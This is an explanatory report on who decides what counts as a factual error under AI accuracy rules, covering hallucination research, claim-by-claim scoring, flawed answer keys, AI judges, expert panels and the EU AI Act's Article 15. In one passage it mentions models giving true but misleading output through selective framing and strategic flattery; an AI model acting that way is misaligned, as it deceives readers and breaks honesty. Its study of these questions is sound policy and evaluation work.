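# Who decides what counts as a factual error under AI accuracy rules

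## What accuracy rules apply to and what makes an output an error

Accuracy rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are laws, standards and official guidance that require an AI system's outputs to be correct, or correct often enough for the system's purpose. In the European Union they include the AI Act, the general statute on AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs information about people. Medical device regulation, defamation law and consumer protection law also apply to AI outputs, although most of that law predates computers that could write fluent prose. Few of these rules include a method for showing that a particular generated sentence is wrong. A factual error is an output that a given rule treats as an incorrect statement about the world. The test differs from rule to rule, so the same sentence may be an error under one rule but not under another.

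### How a model comes to write something false

A generative language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. It splits text into short units called tokens, calculates how likely each token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, attribute false output to this design because it relies on correlations between words and does not check facts. Some products first search the web and add the pages they find to the model's input, but the model still generates its answer in the same way and can misstate their contents.

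Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur in millions of documents, but a private individual's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in the training text once or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

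They also proved a lower limit on errors of this kind. Suppose someone uses the model to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, by counting as valid any statement to which the model gives more than a threshold probability. Then:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Both corrections are small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model that cannot separate right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore generate wrong ones, even if every sentence in its training data was true. In the simplest case, the minimum error rate equals the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If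 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof covers base models, which are models straight after the first stage of training. It does not show that errors are unavoidable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never make one. Later training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score.

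*HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen models in artificial settings where the designers know every fact in advance. It found that leading models made almost no errors about information directly in front of them, but still made mistakes about what they had seen earlier and what would follow from an action.

### False, unfaithful and misleading outputs

A hallucination is a plausible output from a generative model that is false or unsupported by its sources. The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, also counts nonsensical output in its *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report*. Even the narrower definition covers two separate faults. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no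 real address. A researcher who works on summaries would mark the reply wrong because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general knowledge questions would mark it right.

Both faults occur in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. For a New York Times story, republished in The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), the start-up Oumi checked the answers to 4,326 searches. One overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986, as a Jamaican newspaper reported the next day. Another linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the share of overviews that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers that their links did not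 fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, so whether the overviews improved depends on whether one measures truth or support from sources.

Some uses of AI require output that is both faithful to its source and factually correct. Fox Rothschild's *The United Kingdom’s Information Commissioner’s Office has issued guidance* (2024) reports an example from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, in which a summary of customer complaints must reflect the underlying documents and also be correct about the customer. Misreading a document can itself produce a false statement about a person. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) describes how ChatGPT summarised a real court complaint for a journalist and wrongly stated that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement.

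An output can also be true and faithful to its source, yet leave the reader with a false belief. A chatbot might write that a man "was sued for fraud in 2019" and omit that the court threw the case out. The sentence would pass a check against an answer key. Data protection law is stricter. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) describes a duty to take reasonable steps so that personal data are not "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", and the omission might well count as misleading. Li and colleagues consider misleading but accurate output, such as selective framing and strategic flattery, a blind spot of the AI Act. They also fear that rising accuracy will make readers less inclined to check. That is plausible, but their argument draws on studies of how people rely on AI tools, not on evidence from accuracy rules in operation.

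### Four questions behind every finding of error

Anyone who finds an error in an AI output has decided, sometimes without noticing, what the output asserted, what reference standard to judge it against, who bears the burden of proof, and who makes the ruling.

Working out what an output asserted requires splitting it into claims that can be checked individually. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports revenue of $2.1 billion against a forecast of $2.3 billion, and the model writes that the company exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. The revenue figure is correct, but the company actually fell short of the forecast. Under their definition, one false claim makes the output a hallucination. They also insist on treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims with different tests.

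Courts also consider whether an output states a fact. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), on an AI Overview that linked a publisher to scams, separates assertions of fact, which evidence can prove or disprove, from opinions, which cannot be true or false. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the plaintiff in that case had to show that readers could reasonably take the output as describing "actual facts" about him.

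The reference standard is the answer key, document, measurement or expert judgement against which someone marks an output right or wrong. Liu and colleagues divide the choice of standard into three parts: what counts as true for the task, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. The reply about Sherlock Holmes is wrong if the passage takes precedence over the real world, but right otherwise. They concede that open-ended questions have no complete standard, so evaluators must use a bounded one, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. The standard may also contain mistakes. Google objected to Oumi's figures partly because SimpleQA, the set of questions and answers behind them, included incorrect information. The ICO warns that there may be no objective standard for some judgements, such as whether a social media post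 is offensive. In those cases, a high score shows only that the system agrees with the people who labelled the test data.

In Liu and colleagues' scheme, a claim compared with a standard is classed as true, false or unknown. Researchers can leave a claim as unknown, but a court has to find for one side. The burden of proof determines which side loses if neither establishes the fact, so in practice the court treats an unknown claim as true or false. Suppose an AI system's output states that a company pays its suppliers late, and neither side produces any records. The court treats the claim as false if the system's provider must prove it, but lets it stand if the company must disprove it.

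The last question is who the adjudicator is, meaning the person, panel or program that makes the comparison. Oumi used AI models to mark the output of other models, because people cannot efficiently check thousands of answers by hand, but these AI judges also make mistakes. Under most legal rules, the company behind the system is the first adjudicator, when it tests the product or answers a complaint. A regulator or court steps in if somebody contests the result.

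### Error rates and single statements

The ICO distinguishes two meanings of "accuracy". Statistical accuracy is the proportion of answers a system gets right, measured against test data with correct labels. The accuracy principle in data protection law concerns whether information about a particular person is correct.

The AI Act's accuracy duty is about error rates. The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in education, employment and law enforcement, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". It also requires providers, which develop and supply these systems, to declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

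Medical device regulators also look at performance across many cases. In the ICO's example, a tool for detecting malignant tumours can be checked against the known outcomes of past patients, which are a fairly firm reference standard. Free text is harder to grade, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sought views on the problem in a discussion paper in August 2026. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper is not guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that one option in the paper is for clinicians to adjudicate the outputs.

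Defamation law, by contrast, concerns single statements. If a chatbot falsely calls a woman a thief, she need not show that it is often wrong. Evidence that it is usually right does not make the accusation true, although it may be relevant to whether the provider was at fault. Data protection law also covers individual statements, but organisations need only take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, and Bird & Bird's *ICO's third consultation on generative AI* notes that how accurate the data must be depends on what they are used for.

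The two approaches can give opposite verdicts on the same system. Consider one that produces a million answers a day, with a declared accuracy of 99.5%. If it performs exactly as declared, the number of false answers to expect is:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.995) = 5,000 a day

That is about 1.8 million a year. The provider has met its declared metric, but any one of the 5,000 may harm someone. Most will probably be harmless, like a wrong opening date for a museum, but the metric counts them the same as a false accusation of fraud. The risk to a person or company also grows with the number of answers about them. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false answer among *n* answers would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which passes 50% at 139 answers and is above 99% at 1,000. Real errors tend to cluster, however. A model that confuses two companies with similar names may repeat the mistake many times,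 yet make no errors about a better-documented company.

The numbers are far larger for a search engine. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or roughly 570 million an hour. If every search returned an AI overview, the 9% error rate that Oumi measured in February 2026 would produce about 51 million wrong answers an hour; Oumi's own estimate is tens of millions. Google replied that the test questions do not resemble what people search for. That is a fair objection to the rate, but on the same assumption, even a rate one hundredth as high would produce about half a million wrong answers an hour.

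### The regimes compared

Consumer protection law instead covers the seller's claims about how accurate the product is. It matters most in the United States, which, according to Li and colleagues, has a patchwork of consumer protection, competition and sectoral rules rather than a single accuracy duty.

| Regime | What it judges | Reference standard | First decision-maker | Final decision-maker |
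|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | The system's error rate | Test data and the declared metric | Provider, with an outside assessor for some systems | Market surveillance authority, subject to the courts |
| Medical device rules | The device's performance in its intended use | Patient outcomes or clinicians' judgement | Manufacturer | Regulator or notified body (an independent assessor), subject to the courts |
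| Data protection | Information about an identifiable person | The facts about that person, in light of the purpose | Controller (the body that decides why and how to use the data) | Data protection authority, subject to the courts |
| Defamation | A statement that damages a reputation | Evidence before the court | Trial judge or jury | Appeal court |
| Consumer protection | The seller's claims about accuracy | Tests and other evidence behind the claims | Consumer protection agency or trial court | Appeal court |

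Suppose a chatbot says "this company is being sued for fraud" when no such lawsuit exists. The sentence is a claim of fact, and court records would normally settle whether it is true.

- Under the AI Act, an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system and Article 15 does not apply to it; in a high-risk system the sentence would add one error to the rate. The company could complain to the market surveillance authority, the only remedy that Munich Regional Court I found in the parts of the Act already in force.
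- Medical device rules would not apply, because the sentence has no medical purpose.
- Under the GDPR the company has no claim, since the regulation protects only natural persons. If the sentence named the company's director, the director could ask for correction or erasure.
- In defamation law the sentence is a strong candidate for liability, provided that readers would take it as fact. The outcome would still depend on who must prove what and, in American courts, on whether the provider was at fault.
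- Under consumer protection law the sentence would matter mainly as evidence, e.g., if the seller had advertised that its chatbot checks every statement against court records.

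## How an output is scored as right or wrong

An accuracy figure such as 99.5% summarizes thousands of judgments. To produce it, evaluators split each answer into claims, choose a reference standard, compare the claims with it, settle disagreements and turn the judgments into a rate. Their choices at these steps can change the figure by ten percentage points or more, even if the answers stay the same.

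### One answer, scored step by step

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, set out the whole procedure. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media and gathered 170 answers from eleven language models. One question was whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. It is, but one model answered that a call normally incurs a fee. Here is a longer version of that answer, made up for illustration:

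> Calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. The number is 119, which also reaches the fire service. The hospital may charge for treatment. Calls from foreign tourists have doubled since 2019. The crews are very polite.

Niwa and colleagues first used a language model to split each answer into claims that make a single point and can stand alone. The model replaced pronouns with names, filled in missing dates and causes, and checked that each claim was specific enough to verify. The paragraph above yields six claims because its second sentence contains two.

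The team checked claims only against evidence from 1,397 approved web domains, mostly those of public bodies, news organisations and companies. They left out two fact-checking sites, whose articles might already contain a verdict on the claim. The answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, so the team judged each claim as of the day they collected the evidence, unless the claim itself named a time.

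Three professional annotators then compared each claim with the same set of pages and marked it "true", "false" or "not enough information". A mark of true or false came with evidence, so it overrode "not enough information" even when two of the three annotators had chosen that label. If some annotators said true and others false, the majority won. These rules settled 98% of the claims, and two more annotators discussed the rest.

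In the ambulance answer, the claim about the fee is false. The two claims about the number 119 and the one about hospital charges are true. Suppose the approved sources do not settle the claim about tourists. The remark about polite crews is an opinion. The answer could then receive any of these scores:

| Scoring rule | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True claims, out of those found true or false | 3 of 4 | 75% |
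| True claims, out of all factual claims | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Only the claim that answers the question | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| The whole answer, which fails if any claim is false | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Someone who wanted to know whether the ambulance was free would probably agree with the zeros. But if the answer had been right about the fee and wrong about the fire service, it would still have failed under the whole-answer rule, even though it answered the reader's question. Longer answers are also more likely to fail under this rule. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with eleven claims, about the average in this study, has only a 57% chance of being free of errors.

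The choice of denominator matters just as much across the full set. Of 1,913 claims, the annotators found 929 true and 250 false, could not settle 559, and set aside 175 as opinions or otherwise impossible to check. The error rate is 21% counting only the settled claims, but 14% including the unsettled ones. When Niwa and colleagues had six models check the claims, all six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the gap was statistically significant for only three. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so an overall average would mostly reflect the details.

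### Fixed answer keys

Evaluators can use a fixed answer key, a source document, a panel of experts or a proof that a computer can check, instead of collecting web pages for each claim. An answer key is easy to reuse, but it suits only questions with short, stable answers. Comparing an output with a source document shows whether it is faithful to the document, not whether it is true. Experts can judge questions that have no written answer, but they are expensive and sometimes disagree. A formal proof leaves the least room for dispute, but few everyday claims can be proved this way.

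The FACTS Parametric test uses a typical answer key. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), its designers confirmed the answers to its 2,104 questions in Wikipedia. Such keys can be wrong, and a well-studied example is SimpleQA, which Oumi used to test Google's AI Overviews. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google first cut the test from 4,326 questions to 1,218 by removing near-duplicates, rebalancing the topics and taking other steps. They then compared the answers with other sources and dropped another 145 questions, about 12% of those remaining, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted.

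An answer key can also be too exact. One SimpleQA question is how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913, and the key's answer is 200. One model answered 180, and the automatic grader marked that answer differently on different runs. When Haas and colleagues replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. They then discarded questions that all the leading models got right, and the score fell to 55.6. A score on questions chosen for their difficulty is a poor measure of how often an ordinary user would meet an error.

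Answer keys written by specialists have similar faults. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many academic fields. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts review every question, ran several models on each one eight times, and left the final decision to their own experts. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised and approved 1,143, and classed 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. The team works at Alibaba, which develops models, and it used model answers as evidence, which may have biased some corrections towards answers that models tend to give.

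For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a 2026 audit led from Yale University, Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to review six sets of physics problems in their own subfields. Of 308 apparent errors by models, they attributed 194 to a faulty question or answer key, 95 to the grader, and only 19 to the model itself. In one case, the key gave the tension in a rope as (√6/18)P, where P is the weight of a ball. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the equivalent answer P/(3√6), but the grading program scored it zero.

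On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, that model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, mostly because the team removed 86 faulty questions. The model averaged about 96 right answers out of 202 before the audit and about 91 out of 116 after it. For four of the six sets, including this one, the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any question where its answer matched a wrong key. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after are not strictly comparable, but they have strong evidence that most of the apparent errors were not the model's.

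### Source documents

When a claim is checked against a source document, the adjudicator only has to decide whether the document supports it, but people often disagree even about that. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 1,749 human-labelled examples from 14 datasets. Four language models judged each example, and three AI judges screened the reasoning whenever a model contradicted the human label. The researchers then inspected the remaining 344 cases by hand and found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all examples) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%). Since they did not inspect the other 1,405 examples, the true numbers are probably higher.

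Two people reviewed each of the 344 cases, and in the first round they agreed on only 52.4%. One case depended on whether a reader could be expected to know that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club. Others depended on rounding, such as whether a document that gives 1000.3 supports a statement that gives 1000. After the corrections, MiniCheck, a specialised checking model, fell from second place to fifth.

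People also find it hard to judge whether an answer is faithful to a document without being swayed by whether it is true. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), three annotators decided whether each of 120 answers came from the passages given to a model or from its training. Their majority disagreed with the automatic label on 20 answers. In 18 of those, the label traced the answer to the passage, while the annotators traced it to the model's training. The paper attributes this to people taking a plainly false answer as the model's mistake even when it repeats the passage faithfully.

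People overlook errors too. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that annotators who reviewed a language model's suggestions raised the number of recorded errors in one dataset from 1,627 to 2,131. Automatic checkers can do the opposite and flag supported claims as errors. In a human audit of 300 claims for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), among claims on which annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of one checker's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. If a checker with those rates reported that 20% of claims were unsupported, and every unconfirmed label should have been the opposite one, the real share would be about 15%.

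### Machine-checkable proof

When a formal proof is the standard, someone writes a statement and its proof in a language a program can read. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so nobody has to vote on whether the proof is valid.

Someone still has to translate the original sentence into the formal language, and that step is error-prone. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) re-examined 375 items from two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, and found annotation errors in about 42% of the items from each. Leading models scored 11 to 23 points higher against the corrected versions. If the formula does not match the sentence, a valid proof establishes a different claim. Most claims in an ordinary answer also have no useful formal version. For example, no proof can establish whether an ambulance call in Japan costs money, because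 that depends on Japanese policy.

### AI judges compared with human experts

Niwa and colleagues put the cost of their human labels at about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $14,000 in total. AI judges are cheaper, but *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), a paper from the FDA's device centre, warns that any error in the judge carries over into the score of the system it evaluates.

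Medicine has the most systematic evidence on how closely AI judges match experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. In the 13 studies whose simple agreement rates it compared, AI judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Agreement was higher on narrow factual tasks. It was 89% in a study that checked 13,290 statements in hospital summaries, compared with 73% for mental health counselling.

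Those percentages depend on how one measures agreement. If most answers are acceptable, two judges who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than expected by chance. One study in the review reported 80% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.59. In another, an AI judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of the experts only 51%. Doctors also disagree with each other, and on complex reasoning tasks models agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed among themselves, according to *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026).

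An AI judge can agree with human raters on most answers and still produce a badly wrong final score if its mistakes mostly go one way. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an AI judge with human raters on answers to legal questions. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge wrongly failed 10.8%, often because they were correct but not specific enough, and wrongly passed only 0.9%. As a result, the judge put the system's accuracy at 62.1%, while the human raters put it at 72.0%.

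### Three experts and a perfect system

The usual safeguard against one person's mistakes is a panel. Suppose that three experts answer yes-or-no questions, and that each is right 85% of the time, independently of the others. Then:

- all three are right with probability 0.85³ = 0.614
- exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.325
- the majority is right with probability 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

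The panel's majority answer is right about 94% of the time, so a system that always gave the true answer would contradict the panel on the other 6% of questions and score about 94%. A system that was right as often as the panel, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the panel's, would score 89%. A system that always gave the panel's answer, including its mistakes, would score 100%.

Adding more experts helps as long as their mistakes are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this principle, the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, to AI judges. Under the theorem, if every voter is better than chance and votes independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the panel grows. The majority of nine such experts would be right more than 99% of the time.

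Real experts share textbooks, training and professional habits. Suppose all three have learned the same wrong rule, which misleads them on 10% of the questions, and each is independently right 94.4% of the time on the rest. Each expert is still right 85% of the time overall, but their majority is now right only 89% of the time. Adding experts with the same training could never raise that above 90%. If all three made the same mistakes on every question, the panel would be no better than one expert, and a perfect system scored against its answers would get 85%. Checking for unanimous votes wouldn't reveal the problem, because the experts all agree on every question where the rule misleads them.

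AI judges can share so many errors that a majority vote is barely more accurate than a single judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models from different companies choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 98% of the time. All three chose wrongly on the same pair 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent.

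To express the loss, Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges would carry the same statistical information as *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For a separate panel of ten smaller judges, ρ was 0.206, so the panel provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges. Neither experiment used factual claims like the ambulance one, so the exact numbers may not apply to such claims. Still, a provider that reports unanimous approval from several AI judges has much less evidence than the number of judges suggests.

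### When the experts' own answers are wrong

Theoretical physics is a test case for scoring systems that perform about as well as the people who wrote the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems, which specialists supplied along with the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The team asked for numerical answers wherever possible to avoid needing an AI judge to decide whether two formulas were equivalent.

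The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to have failed several problems. When the team asked the specialists about these, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every case, the specialist's corrected solution matched Astra's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, and each faulty solution left in the answer key would have lowered that score by two percentage points. Chandra and colleagues also found two problems whose wording didn't specify a convention, and accepted more than one answer to them. No system solved the one problem Astra missed, whose intended solution involves what they call "some play on the terms in the prompt".

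The specialists could recognise their errors because anyone with the right training can repeat a calculation. However, the account describes rechecking only the problems that Astra seemed to have failed. If a specialist and the model had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct.

Any rule that treats experts as the final authority counts disagreement with them as error. While systems are much worse than the experts, this makes little difference, because most disagreements are the system's errors. Once systems are about as good as the experts, much of the measured error may be the experts' own. If a regulator required 95% agreement with the three-expert panel above, a perfect system would be expected to fail, and a system that copied the panel's mistakes would pass. Ansari and colleagues point out that developers who train their models to match a flawed answer key may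 also teach them its mistakes.

A regulator or court still needs someone to make the final decision, but a rule can let the provider contest individual marks before the ruling becomes final. The contested questions can then go to new experts, who should see neither the original key nor the system's answer, because a fluent solution may persuade an expert even when it is wrong. This works for a calculation or a date, but less well for a question such as whether a summary of a patient's notes leaves out something important, where a second panel may only add another opinion. In such cases the provider could at least report how often the experts agreed with each other, next to how often the system agreed with them.

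## How the EU AI Act leaves the accuracy measure to providers and standards bodies

The EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy, prescribes no metric and does not define a factual error, so a company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU has to choose its own scoring rule and reference standard. The Act requires this company, the provider, to justify its measure and publish the result, and lets public authorities challenge what it did.

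### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their lifecycle. The Act does not define accuracy, but it defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the law. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore has some influence over what counts as accurate enough. For example, it can defend a lower level of accuracy for a tool that drafts letters for a caseworker to check than for the same model sold to decide claims.

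Article 15 also gives the Commission a task, which is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods "as appropriate", together with bodies such as metrology authorities. Nothing in the article makes such a benchmark binding, so the firm obligation is still the provider's duty to declare its levels and metrics. Other parts of the Act fill in some of the detail:

- Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. A provider may not look at the results first and then decide what counts as a pass.
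- Article 10 requires test data that represent the people and situations the system will meet, and that are as free of errors as possible.
- Article 13 requires the instructions to tell deployers, the organisations that use the system, what accuracy to expect and what could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people.
- Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation with test logs, signed test reports and an explanation of why the chosen metrics suit this system. Authorities can read it, but the public generally cannot.

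In a request to the standards bodies, the Commission defines accuracy broadly, as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy. ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group that quotes the request, criticised the draft law in 2022 for relying on accuracy metrics. It was concerned about cancer diagnosis, where a system can have high statistical accuracy and still miss many tumours. If 1% of patients have cancer, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99% of the time but detects no cancer. Under the Commission's definition, a false sentence matters only if it interferes with the task the system was designed for.

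### Which generative systems fall under it

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, a category based on use rather than technology. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU product law already requires an outside assessment, or if its intended use is listed in Annex III. According to the European Commission, that list covers certain uses in education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A language model that marks exam essays or ranks job applicants will normally be high-risk. A system used for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks can be exempt, unless it profiles people.

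Article 15 does not cover search summaries, translation tools or ordinary chatbots, however many false statements they produce. Some cases are borderline. A public website that uses a model to explain the rules on housing benefit is probably not covered, because it does not evaluate anybody's eligibility. If the benefits office uses the same model to apply those rules to a claimant's income and rent, the system is covered.

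A company that takes a general chatbot and sells it for a high-risk use becomes the provider and takes on the accuracy duty. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act, obliges the chatbot's original provider to give the new one documentation, known failure modes and technical access. This obligation does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A supplier under contract must still agree in writing what information and access the new provider needs.

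The companies that make the underlying general-purpose models have a separate duty to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. None of these duties requires a particular level of factual accuracy. The voluntary code of practice for these companies lists a tendency to hallucinate among the traits to consider when assessing systemic risks, but sets no maximum error rate. A company can follow the whole code even if its model invents a criminal record for a private citizen. The Act leaves that problem to data protection and defamation law.

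The accuracy duty does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the supporting standards were late and the Commission proposed a delay. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products.

The Omnibus also limits overlap with EU product laws, such as those on toys and lifts. Where one of these laws protects people at least as well as an AI Act requirement, the Commission may restrict that requirement, provided overall protection does not fall. Article 15 is among the articles it may restrict. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and obligations this affects, so for now some manufacturers cannot know whether they will have to declare accuracy under the Act, their product law, or both.

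### From the provider to the courts

The provider is the first to judge its system's accuracy, and for most uses in Annex III it also carries out the official assessment. It checks the system against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to see the accuracy tests of an exam-marking or benefits system, for example, before it goes on sale. A notified body, which is an independent assessor, must examine a biometric system if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards or if none exist. It also examines products for which product law requires outside assessment, and under the Omnibus it checks them against the AI Act's requirements too.

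Harmonised standards are voluntary European technical standards that influence the provider's choice. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to public authorities, which have to disprove compliance. A provider that uses its own method has to show that the method is good enough.

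Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products, can demand a system's documentation and test data, test the system, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies. Authorities can also act against a system that meets every requirement if it still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

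A provider can contest such an order in a national court, which can ask the EU's Court of Justice what "appropriate" means. The Court can also interpret the standards. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission accepted that harmonised standards form part of EU law once they are cited in the Official Journal. No court has yet decided how accurate a system must be under Article 15, and none is likely to before 2028.

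### The missing accuracy standard

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. In its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), the European Commission listed accuracy among ten topics, asked for "objectively verifiable criteria" and ways to check compliance, and set a deadline of 31 January 2025. The Commission issued the formal request in May 2023 and revised it in June 2025. The committee missed both the January deadline and a later one in August 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including forming a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

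Work on the accuracy standard has since gone back to an early stage. Accuracy and robustness used to share a draft, prEN 18229-2, and the Serbian standards institute's page *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS) still listed that number under both topics in May 2026. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed the same number as "Transparency". The German standards body's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN), gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a separate accuracy project, prEN 18229-4, with no draft listed, and the same start date for robustness. DIN's entry for prEN 18229-2 is titled "Accuracy and robustness" but describes a transparency standard, with a draft dated January 2027.

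The accuracy standard will therefore almost certainly miss the end-of-2026 target. A draft still has to go through a public enquiry, where people outside the standards bodies can also comment, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. The Commission must then review the finished text before citing it. All this could happen by December 2027, but the committee's record gives reason to doubt it.

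The published description of the new project is two sentences long. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the standard will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy, and will not be specific to any sector. A standard that has to cover exam marking, credit scoring and border control can hardly set a percentage for each, so it will more likely set out how to choose, measure and report a metric. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says that useful general criteria are inherently hard to derive for such varied systems, and recommends a general principle for determining the appropriate level of accuracy.

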